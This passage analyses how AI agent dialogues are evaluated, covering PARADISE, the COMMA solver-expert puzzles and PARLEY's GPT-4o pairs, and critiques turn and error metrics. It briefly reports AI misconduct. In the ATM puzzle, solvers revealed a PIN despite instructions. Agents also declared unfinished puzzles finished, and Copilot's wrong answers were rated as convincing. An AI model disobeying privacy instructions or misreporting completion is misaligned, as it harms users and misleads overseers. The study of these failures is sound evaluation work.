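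A defender of PARADISE can reply that these calls were a poor test. More than 90% of the requests succeeded, and the satisfaction scores ranged only from 3.8 to 4.7, so there was little failure or dissatisfaction for a regression to explain. The annotators were also guessing how the patrons felt. The formula allows costs other than turns and minutes, so an evaluator who thinks that rapport matters can measure it and estimate its weight by regression.

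The points about the data are fair. The last one saves the formula by making it less informative, because an evaluator who can add any feature with either sign is no longer testing whether satisfaction depends on success and costs. The library calls don't settle that question, but they show that a long exchange can be part of good service. In one call, a patron and a librarian went through seven stretches of dialogue about a single title, *The Dog Whisperer*, before the librarian found it.

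### Satisfied users and wrong answers

Evaluators now use PARADISE mostly as a baseline for newer methods, according to the review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021). But Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues applied it to GitHub Copilot, a modern AI assistant, in *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment* (2026). Programmers asked Copilot whether a health-records program met American privacy and security rules, and where in the code it did so.

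The programmers rated the assistant's answers about code locations 3.34 out of 4. The same locations scored 0.203 out of 1 on F1, a measure of accuracy, when compared with experts' answers. In one case, a programmer asked about creating passwords, and the assistant pointed to the code for resetting them. The programmer strongly agreed.

When the researchers fitted the PARADISE formula to 32 of the dialogues, task success was not kept as a predictor of satisfaction. Satisfaction fell as the assistant's responses got longer and as it gave information in more turns. The number of those turns was practically a measure of dialogue length, since its correlation with the total number of turns was 0.98. Satisfaction rose when the assistant took the initiative. Length therefore lowered the performance score but errors did not, because users can't mark down wrong answers they don't recognise. Walker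 and colleagues had proposed using the score as a reward for training agents. Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues advise against training on theirs, because it would make wrong answers more convincing but no less common.

A pair of AI agents has no user to rate the conversation, but a language model could rate it instead. In *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025), a model scored users' satisfaction from transcripts, and human reviewers agreed with it in over 87% of cases. However, the reviewers were also inferring satisfaction from the text, partly from signs such as thanks and complaints. Such signs can mislead when both speakers are AI agents, because the agents can thank each other throughout a failed task.

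Another option is to ask the person who gave the agents the task for ratings. That person can judge the result if they know enough to spot mistakes, but they may never read the dialogue. In that case, their ratings would give a weight for errors but none for length, unless a longer dialogue kept them waiting or added to their bill.

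## COMMA: puzzles shared between a solver and an expert

COMMA scores pairs of AI agents without ratings, using a program that checks each of the solver's actions for mistakes and counts the turns. Ossowski and colleagues published the benchmark in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. They borrowed the division of knowledge from the game *Keep Talking and Nobody Explodes*. They also had in mind an organisation whose own AI agent can see private records and has to consult an outside agent that can't.

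COMMA has ten types of puzzle. Some closely follow the bomb game, such as the five-stage memory puzzle and the wire panel, which has the same rules for four wires. In the keypad puzzle, the solver describes four unusual symbols, and the expert finds the one column in the manual that contains them all and gives the order for pressing them. The password puzzle has 35 possible words, the colour puzzle requires pressing groups of squares in an order set by a table, and the LED puzzle requires arithmetic with letters. In the maze, the solver steers a mouse to a coloured sphere. The "Who" puzzle uses labels that sound alike, such as "their" and "they're", which can confuse people who speak to each other, but models that exchange text can see the spelling.

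In one of the two puzzles that don't involve bombs, the solver has a photograph of a skin lesion and a patient's record, and must choose a diagnosis and a treatment. In the other, it must log in to a cash machine (ATM), check the balance, and withdraw $300 if the account holds at least $500 or deposit $100 if it holds less. In both, the solver must keep private details from the expert.

At each turn, the solver receives a picture of the puzzle, the possible actions and the dialogue so far. It can write to the expert or name one or more actions, which the program carries out. The solver is instructed to act only when certain, and otherwise to describe the picture and ask. The expert is instructed to be as concise and precise as possible and to ask for anything missing. Some of the brevity in the dialogues may therefore come from these instructions.

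An attempt ends after ten turns or three mistakes. Most models played 100 versions of each puzzle, with one copy as the solver and another as the expert. Ossowski and colleagues also included a random solver, which chooses among the possible actions without receiving the puzzle or the expert's messages.

The models tested on COMMA date from 2024 and 2025. The newest is OpenAI's o4-mini (April 2025), so the scores come from models far behind those of late 2026. Newer benchmarks use different tasks, so their results can't update COMMA's scores. Parekh and colleagues used the bomb game itself, with a running clock. In *Sanzaru* (2026), agents relay information to whichever partner can act on it and reword it for each recipient.

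### Counting mistakes and turns

For Average Mistakes, the program counts the solver's mistakes in each attempt, and the evaluators average the totals across puzzles. The published table's heading includes a percentage sign, but the figures are counts between 0 and 3.

Average Conversation Length is the number of turns the solver took to reach the solution, averaged across puzzles. If the solver failed, the puzzle counts as ten turns, the maximum.

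| Solver and expert | Success rate | Average mistakes | Average solver turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and GPT-4o | 65.1% | 0.93 | 4.95 |
| o4-mini and o4-mini | 50.9% | 1.22 | 4.17 |
| LLaVA-CoT and LLaVA-CoT | 9.9% | 2.27 | 2.82 |
| R1-OneVision and R1-OneVision | 9.7% | 2.22 | 2.71 |

LLaVA-CoT and R1-OneVision are small open models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

o4-mini's overall success rate is 50.9%, but its average across the ten puzzles is 39.8%. The standard errors imply that it played the wire puzzle, where it succeeded 99% of the time, about 100 times and each of the others about 30 times. Pooling all those attempts gives 50.9%. If every puzzle has equal weight, o4-mini's lead over GPT-4o in success rate shrinks from 18 percentage points to seven, and it averages 1.43 mistakes, about the same as GPT-4o's 1.41. The human figures change less, to 62% success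 and 1.00 mistakes.

### Short dialogues from solvers that ignore the expert

R1-OneVision took 45% fewer turns than the human solver, but it made 2.4 times as many mistakes and solved about a seventh as many puzzles. For each puzzle solved, it used about 28 turns and made 23 mistakes, while the human solver used 7.6 turns and made 1.4 mistakes. An evaluator who measured only dialogue length would consider R1-OneVision efficient.

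Ossowski and colleagues observed that these open reasoning models often have short dialogues because the solver tries actions on its own and ignores the expert's advice. They suggest that the models were trained on problems whose prompts contain all the information needed to answer. Such a model may keep reasoning about a picture of some wires when it should ask the expert for the rules.

On the wire panel, R1-OneVision did no better than guessing, even though it could see the wires and had a partner with the manual. It succeeded 45% of the time and averaged only 0.18 turns and 1.87 mistakes, while the random solver succeeded 57% of the time and averaged 1.70 mistakes. Panels have three to six wires. If each size is equally common, a guesser that picks from all the wires each time, including those it has already tried, should succeed about 55% of the time before its third mistake.

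A short dialogue on the same puzzle can also end in success. On the wire panel, o4-mini averaged 1.09 turns and 0.32 mistakes and succeeded in 99% of attempts, though its dialogues averaged less than one turn longer than R1-OneVision's. The human solver averaged 2.10 turns and 0.10 mistakes and always succeeded.

A solver that says little doesn't always do much worse. On the skin-lesion puzzle, the human solver averaged 4.60 turns and o4-mini 0.80, but their success rates were 60% and 57%, and o4-mini made slightly fewer mistakes. o4-mini may have known enough about skin conditions to manage without the expert, whose manual consists of ordinary medical guidance. That knowledge would not help with the arbitrary rules for cutting wires.

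### Low error counts from solvers that get nowhere

The ATM puzzle reverses the usual relation between mistakes and success.

| ATM solver | Success rate | Average mistakes | Average solver turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, with GPT-4o as expert | 100% | 0.00 | 5.56 |
| GPT-4o | 47% | 1.66 | 4.40 |
| QwenVL | 0% | 0.18 | 10.00 |
| Random | 0% | 0.18 | 10.00 |

GPT-4o made nine times as many mistakes as the random solver but completed nearly half of the transactions. The random solver used all ten turns and never completed one. It probably made so few mistakes because random key presses are very unlikely to enter the right PIN, so it seldom got far enough to attempt the wrong transaction.

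QwenVL, an open model that had the picture and an expert to consult, got the same three scores as the random solver. In total, seven solvers never completed the ATM puzzle. Five of them made no more mistakes than any of the four AI models that sometimes completed it.

The maze also penalises only a few of the possible wrong actions. Pressing the final button in the wrong place counts as a mistake, but wandering around the maze does not. GPT-4o averaged 0.17 mistakes and the human solver 0.40, although the human solved 80% of the mazes and GPT-4o 4%. LLaVA 1.6, another open model, averaged 0.16 mistakes and solved none.

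In the password puzzle, the solver changes five letters, each with three possible values, and then presses a submit button. Only one of the 3⁵, or 243, combinations is correct. If a random solver is equally likely to press the submit button or any of the ten buttons that change letters, it should submit about 0.9 times in ten turns, nearly always with a wrong word. The random solver's reported average is 0.94 mistakes. Its error count therefore reflects how often it submitted, and the nine or so other actions in a typical attempt didn't count as mistakes.

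This problem does not show in the averages over all ten puzzles. Across the 12 solvers in the tables, including the human and the random solver, ranking by fewest mistakes gives nearly the same order as ranking by success (rank correlation 0.87), partly because every wrong cut on the wire panel counts as a mistake. A benchmark made up of puzzles like the ATM could easily rank an idle solver above a useful one.

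Neither measure counts disclosures of private information. On the ATM puzzle, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 had the highest success rates of the AI models, but they also revealed the PIN to the expert most often, despite being told not to. o4-mini kept more information private but succeeded only 17% of the time. The human solvers completed every transaction without revealing private information. If an evaluator counted a disclosed PIN as a wrong action, GPT-4o's error count would be higher.

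### Dialogue lengths that don't fit the definition

The definition counts every failed attempt as ten turns, but the published lengths are too low for that. R1-OneVision failed 55% of its wire puzzles, so those failures alone should bring its mean to at least 5.5 turns, yet the table lists 0.18.

The human results don't fit either. The human solver failed every colour puzzle, so the mean length for those puzzles should be exactly ten turns, but the table gives 6.30.

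R1-OneVision's dialogues are much shorter on average than the human solver's in the published figures, but they would be longer under the stated rule. R1-OneVision failed 90.3% of its attempts, so its mean would be at least 9.0 turns. The human solver failed about 35%, which would contribute 3.5 turns to the human mean. The human's successful attempts can't have contributed more than the published average of 4.95, so the human mean would be at most about 8.4.

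Some of the lengths are too low even without the rule for failures. The random solver takes one action per turn, so an attempt must last at least as many turns as it has actions. On the wire panel, the solver averages 2.27 cuts per attempt, counting both wrong and right ones, but its published length is 1.27 turns. On the "Who" puzzle, it averages 2.46 actions, but the published length is 1.46 turns. Both lengths are exactly one turn below the minimum.

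Ossowski and colleagues have released the conversations behind their figures and a program that summarises them, so it should be possible to settle what the dialogue lengths mean. The settings are worth checking before running new models, because the example settings in the released code allow 20 turns, twice the limit used for the published tables.

The limits strongly affect how well a guessing solver does. The 2024 version of Ossowski and colleagues' paper also allowed 20 turns, and the random solver completed every wire and "Who" puzzle, which would have been very unlikely with a limit of three mistakes. In the later version, its success rates on those puzzles were 57% and 44%. On overall partial success, which gives credit for completing some of a puzzle's steps, the random solver scored 56% in the 2024 version, ahead of the best pair of AI agents, two copies of GPT-4V, at 53%. In the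 later version it scored 18.7% and GPT-4V scored 27.6%. Part of that fall came from replacing two easy puzzles that the random solver had always completed, but the wire and "Who" puzzles were in both versions.

### Tokens and the efficiency score

COMMA also has an efficiency score, which measures length in tokens instead of turns. It is the harmonic mean of two numbers, partial success and conciseness:

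*E* = 2*CP* / (*C* + *P*)

*P* is the partial success rate as a number from 0 to 1, and *C* is conciseness, which is higher for agents that use fewer tokens. A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two numbers, so an agent needs a high *P* and a high *C* to score well.

Random play uses hardly any tokens, so its conciseness should be close to 1. Its partial success is 0.187, which gives:

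*E* = (2 × 1 × 0.187) / (1 + 0.187) = 0.32

o4-mini has the highest partial success of any AI model, 0.54, but its efficiency score is only 0.15. Rearranging the formula gives the conciseness that each published score implies.

| Solver | Partial success | Implied conciseness | Efficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, with GPT-4o as expert | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
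| Random | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| o4-mini | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

With a conciseness of 0.09, o4-mini would score only 0.16 even if it solved every puzzle, which is still lower than the score of an agent that presses buttons at random.

Ossowski and colleagues attribute o4-mini's low score to its long chains of reasoning, which count towards length although the partner does not need to read them. Measured in turns, o4-mini's dialogues were slightly shorter than the human solver's. The random solver's results also depend on whether length is measured in turns or tokens, since it used all ten turns on the ATM puzzle but almost no tokens.

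Counting private reasoning makes sense for someone who pays for the tokens or waits for the model to finish. It is less suitable for measuring how much effort the partners spent communicating, because a solver that thinks for a long time and then asks one good question may be easy to work with.

The reasoning probably helped on some puzzles, too. In the LED puzzle, each letter has a value from 0 for A to 25 for Z. The solver multiplies the value of a button's letter by a number that depends on the colour of a light, then subtracts 26 until the result is 25 or less. The button is correct if the result matches the letter diagonally opposite. A yellow light means multiplying by five, so D (3) becomes P (15). o4-mini solved 60% of these puzzles, compared with 12% for GPT-4o and 20% for the human solver.

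PARADISE estimated the weights of success and costs from users' ratings, but COMMA's formula sets them in advance. The formula also ignores mistakes unless they reduce partial success. An agent that cuts two wrong wires before the right one gets the same efficiency score as an agent that cuts the right one immediately, if both use the same number of tokens.

### Four kinds of failure

To find out what went wrong in the dialogues, Ossowski and colleagues sorted failures into four types:

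- **Miscommunication:** one partner doesn't follow the other's instructions. Typically, the solver ignores the expert and tries to solve the puzzle alone.
- **Misinterpretation:** the solver misunderstands the state of the puzzle, for example by getting the colour of a wire wrong.
- **Roleplay:** one partner takes on the other's role. In one dialogue, the expert wrote as if it could see the puzzle.
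- **Repetition loop:** the solver repeats a wrong action in a situation it has already met.

These failures can affect dialogue length and error count differently. A solver that ignores the expert can quickly make its three allowed mistakes, while an expert that acts as if it were the solver may use up turns without causing any wrong action. A repetition loop lengthens the dialogue, but it raises the error count only if the program counts the repeated action as a mistake.

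Misinterpretation can produce a short, cooperative dialogue that still ends in an error. Suppose a three-wire panel is yellow, red and blue from the top, but the solver reports yellow, yellow and blue. The manual's rule is to cut the second wire if none is red, so the expert correctly tells the solver to cut the second. Because the middle wire is red, the solver should have cut the third. An evaluator would not suspect a problem from the number of turns or the expert's reply.

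Another OpenAI model, o1, classified the dialogues. Ossowski and colleagues had picked ten examples of each failure and ten normal dialogues, and revised o1's instructions until it classified 94% of these 50 correctly. Its accuracy on new dialogues could be lower, since they adjusted the instructions to fit those examples. They also acknowledge that o1 may be biased when it judges models from its own family, such as GPT-4o and o4-mini.

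According to o1's classifications, miscommunication and misinterpretation were the most common failures for both o4-mini and the open model LLaMA 3.2. o4-mini was much more successful than LLaMA 3.2, but it still neglected its partner despite its stronger reasoning. The classifications don't measure how many extra turns or mistakes each type of failure caused.

### When more turns stop helping

Ossowski and colleagues also plotted the success rate against the number of turns allowed, averaged over 1,000 attempts for the AI pairs. The rate for AI agents levelled off after about four or five turns, while human solvers continued to improve. Longer dialogues mainly helped the better models, such as o4-mini, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. Several open models did worse than random play at most dialogue lengths.

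The researchers take the plateau as a sign that the agents may not make good use of the earlier dialogue. In a separate test, they let GPT-4o agents see only the latest message. Average partial success fell from 41.7% to 36.2%, so the agents had benefited somewhat from the earlier messages. More than half of the loss came from the maze, where partial success fell from 33% to 3%. On the LED and password puzzles, the agents did slightly better without the earlier messages.

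The limit of three mistakes must also flatten the curve, since a pair that has reached it can't benefit from more turns. On the keypad puzzle, GPT-4o averaged 2.74 mistakes, so at least 74% of the attempts must have reached the limit. The average length was only 1.44 turns, which is possible because a solver can name several buttons in one turn.

Human solvers could still run out of turns. In the memory puzzle, the number on the display determines which button is correct at each of five stages. A solver who reports the number in one turn and presses the button in the next needs ten turns to finish. A single mistake sends the solver back to the first stage with too few turns left to complete the puzzle.

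The human solver completed five of ten memory puzzles, with five mistakes in total. A strikeout takes three mistakes, so at most one of the five failures was a strikeout and at least four were timeouts. The solver might have finished some of these with more turns, so the success rate at ten turns may understate what careful checking could achieve.

### The authors as human players

The researchers, who had designed the puzzles, also served as the human solvers. They made about 100 attempts, roughly ten per puzzle, because recruiting other people would have been too expensive and taken too long. Ossowski and colleagues describe the result as an upper bound on human performance under ideal conditions and expect that outsiders might do worse on average. They also expect people to remain more concise than the models even in a larger sample.

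Knowing the puzzles could make both measures look better. A solver who remembers that the serial number matters can mention it in the first message, which avoids a question and perhaps a wrong cut. A solver new to the puzzles would have to learn from the expert which details to report. The comparison between human and AI solvers therefore partly measures familiarity with the manual.

Even so, the researchers didn't do better on every puzzle. They failed every colour puzzle, as did every AI pair. On the LED puzzle, they averaged 2.00 mistakes, compared with 0.67 for o4-mini. With only about ten human attempts per puzzle, small differences mean little. For example, the standard error for their 60% success rate on the skin-lesion puzzle is 15.5 percentage points.

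The human rows also show a person paired with an AI, since GPT-4o was always the expert. COMMA has no results for two people playing together, so it can't show how much of the remaining failure was due to the AI expert.

The 2024 version of the paper included some attempts with the roles reversed. InternVL 8b, a small open model, had a partial success of 30% when working with another copy of itself and 69% when one of the researchers was the expert. The researchers played each puzzle only three times in this role, and that version had easier puzzles and allowed more turns. But the difference is large enough to suggest that many of the solver's failures depended on its partner. The researchers knew both the manual and the answers, so an expert reading the manual for the first time might have helped less.

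## PARLEY: how success changes as a conversation goes on

In *PARLEY*, published in November 2026, Javier Hernandez and Andrew Wilson of Microsoft Research measured how two AI models' chance of success changes as they talk longer. They ran 400 conversations between two copies of GPT-4o, 100 on each of four puzzles. OpenAI (2026) had retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT that February, so the success rates are weak evidence about current models. But the way Hernandez and Wilson counted turns raises problems that would affect any model.

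PARLEY limits each conversation to 30 turns and counts both agents' turns, whereas COMMA counts only the solver's. In each turn, an agent can use its tools up to ten times to look at its screen, act on the puzzle or write to its partner. A wrong answer uses up time but never ends the conversation, so every failure is a timeout.

| Task | What the pair must do | Success rate | Median turns to success |
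|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | Find four differences between two versions of a picture, with each agent seeing one version | 80% | 5 |
| Grid | Match a 3 × 3 pattern, with one agent placing only Xs and the other only Os | 73% | 4 |
| Map | Guide a partner who can't see the map around obstacles on a 5 × 5 grid | 55% | 19 |
| Tangram | Describe four abstract symbols so that a partner can pick them out in order | 34% | 13 |

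Of the 400 conversations, 242 (60.5%) succeeded. Hernandez and Wilson report that every conversation that finished within six turns was a success. The success rate was 37% for conversations still running at turn 12 and 19% for those still running at turn 20. No conversation that used all 30 turns succeeded. They conclude that conversations reach a practical "point of no return" well before the limit.

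The results for six turns and for 30 turns follow from the rules. A conversation can end early only by succeeding, so every conversation that finished within 25 turns was a success. Only the figures for turns 12 and 20 are evidence of how the agents' chances changed.

Those figures also fall partly because of the 30-turn limit. If every pair had the same chance of finishing on every turn, about 3%, however long it had been talking, about 60% of pairs would finish within 30 turns, as in the experiment. A pair still talking at turn 12 would have 19 turns left and a 44% chance of finishing in time. At turn 20 it would have 11 turns left and a 29% chance. Having fewer turns left would therefore account for about three-quarters of the observed fall from 60.5% to 19%.

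The actual chance of finishing on each turn did decline, however. All 158 failed conversations were still running at turns 12 and 20, so the published percentages imply about 93 successes from turn 12 onwards and 37 from turn 20. The chance of finishing was therefore roughly 4% per turn before turn 12, 3% from turn 12 to turn 19, and 2% after that. Conversations may have deteriorated as they went on, or the pairs with easy puzzles may have finished earlier, so that more of the remaining puzzles were hard.

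### Quick puzzles and slow puzzles

The four tasks take very different numbers of turns even when all goes well. If a map pair moves one square at a time, each move takes two turns, one for the instruction and one for the move, so a route of eight squares takes 16 turns. A pair at turn 12 may simply be three-quarters of the way along its route, while most of the grid pairs that succeed finish well before then.

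Hernandez and Wilson pool the tasks in their percentages for turns 12 and 20, but their other figures allow an estimate for the map task alone. The median successful map conversation took 19 turns, so at least 28 of the 55 successes ended at turn 19 or later. All 45 failures were also still running then. About 28 of the 73 map conversations still going at turn 19 therefore succeeded, or 38%, which is twice the pooled figure for turn 20. The true share would be somewhat higher if several conversations ended on exactly turn 19.

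The difference is also large at turn 12. Successful map conversations averaged 20.1 turns with a standard deviation of 3.2, so at most six of them can have ended before turn 12. Of the 94 or more conversations still running, at least 49 must have succeeded, or 52%, just below the 55% at the start. In the tangram task, only about 17 of the 83 pairs still running at turn 13 succeeded, or 20%.

An evaluator who relied on the pooled figures could stop map-task conversations that were more likely than not to succeed. Suppose a program stops every conversation at turn 12 and gives a new pair the remaining 19 turns. About 205 of the 400 original conversations succeeded within 19 turns, so a fresh start seems to offer a 51% chance of success, compared with 37% for carrying on. In the map task, however, only around 30% of conversations succeeded within 19 turns, while carrying on after turn 12 offered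 a better than even chance. The real benefit of a fresh start would probably be smaller in the other tasks too, because the new pair would get a puzzle that had already proved difficult.

Studies of single AI agents that write software have found the same problem on a larger scale. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) analysed 9,374 attempts by 19 coding agents at 500 tasks. Earlier studies had reported that failed attempts were longer than successful ones, but when Mehtiyev and Assunção compared different agents' attempts at the same task, the successful ones were longer. This comparison controls for task difficulty but not for differences between agents, and better agents may take longer because they check their work more. The result still shows that an attempt's length is a poor sign of failure unless the evaluator knows how long the task usually takes.

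Programs that predict failure can look more accurate than they are for the same reason. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) scores such programs by how often they rate a failed attempt as riskier than a successful one, where guessing scores 0.5. On one set of attempts, programs that read the record of an agent's actions scored 0.73 to 0.75 when attempts at different tasks were pooled. They had mostly learned which tasks were hard, and scored only 0.50 to 0.54 when they compared attempts at the same task.

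Analyzing PARLEY's four tasks separately would remove only some of this confusion, because each conversation has its own randomly generated puzzle. One map may have four obstacles and another seven. The experimenters would have to give many pairs the same map to find out how well a conversation's length predicts whether it will succeed.

### Testing for a point of no return

If 19% of the conversations still running at turn 20 succeed, each may have about a one-in-five chance, or four out of five may be hopeless and the fifth nearly certain to succeed. Only the hopeless ones have passed a point of no return, and the success rate alone isn't enough to identify them.

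Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested individual failed attempts by a coding agent. They reconstructed the state of the agent's work after various steps and let the agent continue from each state many times. If it often succeeded when continuing after step 10 but almost never after step 11, it had lost the task at step 11. They placed the point of no return at the earliest step from which they could be reasonably confident that the agent's chance of success was below 15% and stayed there.

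PARLEY also tested how much of the loss was due to the step limit. An agent continuing from step 60 of 100 normally has only 40 steps left, so the test was repeated on ten attempts with the full 100 steps available to each continuation. In six of the ten, the biggest drop in the agent's chances stayed within three steps of its original position. In the other four it came later, so the step limit had made the agent's position look bad too soon. With a weaker agent, which often ran out of steps, the drop came later in all ten.

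The same test would work for PARLEY, which stores the full record of every conversation. Experimenters could restart each conversation many times from turn 20, first with the 11 turns it had left and then with 30. If success rose sharply with the extra turns, the turn limit would be the main obstacle. If some conversations almost never succeeded even with 30 more turns, those pairs would have passed a point of no return.

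### What the average for successes leaves out

Hernandez and Wilson also tested whether instructions could improve the agents' teamwork. They told both agents to treat first impressions as hypotheses, never resubmit a rejected answer, change one thing at a time, read all feedback before acting, switch strategy after two failures, and describe things precisely. They then ran 200 new conversations, 50 for each of the four tasks. Success rose from 60.5% to 70.5%, which would be unlikely by chance (*p* = 0.019), though no single task improved significantly.

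The average length of successful conversations hardly changed, falling from 11.1 turns to 10.6. When failed conversations are included, at 30 turns each, the average falls from about 18.6 to 16.3, more than four times as large a drop. The table gives both averages for each task, before and after the new instructions. The columns that include failures are calculated from the published success rates and averages.

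| Task | Success rate | Turns, successes only | Turns, failures counted as 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 80% → 88% | 8.0 → 7.0 | 12.4 → 9.8 |
| Grid | 73% → 80% | 6.0 → 4.8 | 12.5 → 9.8 |
| Map | 55% → 68% | 20.1 → 20.7 | 24.6 → 23.7 |
| Tangram | 34% → 46% | 14.7 → 12.4 | 24.8 → 21.9 |
| All | 60.5% → 70.5% | 11.1 → 10.6 | 18.6 → 16.3 |

In the map task, successful conversations became slightly longer on average, while the average for all conversations fell. This could happen if the instructions helped slow pairs succeed that would otherwise have run out of time. The figures would fit, for example, if 55% of pairs still succeeded in an average of 20.1 turns and another 13% now succeeded in about 23. Those additional pairs would use fewer turns than before but raise the average for successes. The rise of 0.6 turns is small enough to be chance, but adding slow successes in this way could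 make a real improvement look like a loss of efficiency.

Pooling also hides some of the improvement among successes. With the new instructions, a larger share of the successes came from the slow map and tangram tasks. If the mix of tasks had stayed the same, the average for successes would have fallen by 0.9 turns instead of 0.5.

Dividing the total number of turns by the number of puzzles solved also accounts for failures. By this measure, the agents took about 31 turns per solved puzzle before the new instructions and 23 after. For the map task, the figure fell from about 45 to 35, although successful map conversations averaged about 20 turns both times.

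These averages don't reflect the full length of failed conversations, because the limit cut them off. Counting failures at the limit of 30 is still better than leaving them out, as long as the evaluator states the rule. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026), a study of agents describing pictures to each other, plots the number of turns both with and without failed rounds. The failed rounds tended to be much longer, which can't be seen in the plot of successes alone.

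Conversations with fewer turns can also contain more text. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents instructions similar to PARLEY's: cite their sources, question their partner, combine what they knew and recalculate the answer before accepting it. The average conversation fell from 18.2 turns to 15.9, but its text grew from 7,854 characters to 11,246. The average score rose from 0.402 to 0.439 out of 1. The saved turns might matter to someone waiting for replies, but someone paying for text would pay 43% more. PARLEY's results measure length only in turns, so they can't show whether its instructions had a similar effect on the amount of text.

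### Six types of failure

Hernandez and Wilson had GPT-4o list every distinct error in each of the 400 conversations. For each error, it recorded the turns where the error appeared and wrote a short description that left out details of the puzzle, such as "The agents repeated a failed approach without variation." It found 1,621 errors, about four per conversation.

Another model converted each description into a list of 3,072 numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings had similar numbers. A clustering program sorted the descriptions into three groups and split each group in two. GPT-4o suggested names for the six resulting types, and the researchers refined those names.

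| Type | Share of errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | 34.7% | The agents declare a puzzle finished when it isn't |
| Feedback integration | 21.2% | An agent goes back to a sequence of symbols that the program has already rejected |
| Grounding | 17.4% | An agent describes the missing objects only as "some items near the towel" |
| Progress tracking | 15.1% | An agent orders a blocked move to the right, then a move down, then another blocked move to the right |
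| Spatial reasoning | 6.0% | An agent who can see the whole map plans a route through an obstacle |
| Visual interpretation | 5.6% | An agent sees three Xs in a pattern that has five |

The procedure would have produced six types whatever the errors were like, so the number has no special significance. The types are also hard to tell apart. An agent that goes back to a rejected answer has ignored feedback, but it may also have lost track of what it has tried. Both types overlap with the repetition loops in COMMA.

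A more serious uncertainty is whether GPT-4o found the right errors, since Hernandez and Wilson report no check against human readers. Sun and colleagues did check their AI judge. They had four experts read 100 conversations and answer the same questions as the judge, such as whether either agent had asked its partner for a specific fact. Agreement between the judge and the majority of experts, corrected for chance, was 0.67 to 0.73 on three questions, but only 0.51 on whether the receiving agent had recalculated the answer before accepting it.

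Judges can also find mistakes that made no difference. Shen and colleagues asked several models to mark the first mistake in an attempt, if there was one. Two of OpenAI's newest models marked a mistake in eight out of ten successful attempts, while a human reader did so in only one of the ten. PARLEY's judge may have marked errors as readily, since it was asked for all errors and told that even successful conversations might contain some.

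### Errors in successful conversations

Failure to use feedback most clearly separated unsuccessful conversations from successful ones, appearing in 78.5% of unsuccessful conversations and 21.5% of successful ones. Verification errors showed the opposite pattern, appearing in 70.3% of unsuccessful conversations and 89.3% of successful ones. Conversations with a verification error failed about 34% of the time, compared with about 64% for those without one.

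Declaring a puzzle finished too early is unlikely to help agents finish it. Hernandez and Wilson suggest that successful pairs were more active. A pair that tries something and checks the result gives the judge many chances to find a mistake, but checking also gives the pair a chance to correct it. A pair that exchanges vague descriptions and never acts may leave fewer obvious errors in the transcript.

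Some research on single agents supports this idea. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that coding agents succeeded more often if they gathered information before editing and spent more of their effort on testing. In one example, two agents made almost the same number of moves on a one-line repair. The successful agent made a single edit and ran several checks, while the other edited the code repeatedly, produced 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests. A failed test in a record like the successful agent's may be a sign of good work.

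Pooling the tasks could also produce this pattern, even if checking doesn't help. Verification errors were most common in the grid and scene tasks, which had the highest success rates. Suppose, in an invented example, that the grid and tangram tasks have 100 conversations each. In the grid task, 90 conversations contain a verification error and 65 of those succeed, compared with 8 of the 10 without one. In the tangram task, 50 contain an error and 14 of those succeed, compared with 20 of the 50 without one. Conversations with an error succeed less often in both tasks. Yet when the tasks are pooled, errors appear in 74% of successes and 66% of failures, because most of the errors are in the easier task.

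In Hernandez and Wilson's statistical model, which accounts for the task and the other types of error, a verification error was associated with an increase of about 16 percentage points in the chance of failure, compared with about 34 points for failing to use feedback. Verification errors therefore look mildly harmful instead of helpful, though the model can't show whether they caused any failures. Visual errors were also more common in successes than in failures in the raw figures (25.6% against 7.6%), but nearly all of them came from the grid task, and they made no significant difference in the model.

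Length distorts these comparisons too, because a longer conversation has more chances for errors. Failed conversations lasted 30 turns and successful ones 11 on average. Failures to use feedback appeared in 78.5% of the failed conversations. If they were equally likely on every turn of every conversation, they would appear in at most about 43% of the successful ones, but they appeared in only half that share. So length explains only part of the gap. Some of the rest may come from the tangram task, which had the most failed conversations and produced nearly two-thirds of these errors.

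A fairer comparison would count only errors from the first few turns, so that every conversation is judged over the same length. The judge recorded the turns where each error appeared, so Hernandez and Wilson could test whether pairs that ignored feedback in the first six turns later failed more often than other pairs still working on the same task at that point.

Evaluators could also count how many errors a pair recovers from. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) defines an error as a decision that was wrong on the evidence available at the time and led away from a solution. A later step can offset an error, so evaluators can measure recovery separately. Recovery seems to be common. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), a study of agents that search for information and write up answers, found at least one error in 36.9% of successful attempts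 and 97.3% of failed ones.

### Whether long conversations cause failure

Hernandez and Wilson suggest that if the agents don't establish a shared understanding early, later turns tend to make the misunderstanding worse. That is plausible, but a pair that misunderstood each other on the second turn and never noticed would produce the same figures, even if the next 28 turns didn't add to the misunderstanding.

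The experiments by Shen and colleagues show how this can happen with a single agent. In half of the failed attempts, the biggest drop in the agent's chance of success came within the first 28% of the steps, often when it adopted a wrong explanation of the problem. The agent then kept working for a long time on a task it was almost certain to fail. In those cases, the length of the attempt was mostly a result of the failure.

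There is also evidence that conversation itself can lower performance. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) reports that models performed 39% worse on average when they received a task bit by bit over several turns than when they received the same kind of task in one complete message. Models that went wrong tended not to recover. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the drop in performance to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, and they reduced the loss by addressing that gap. Both explanations concern how the information arrives, and neither implies that a twentieth turn is worse than a tenth.

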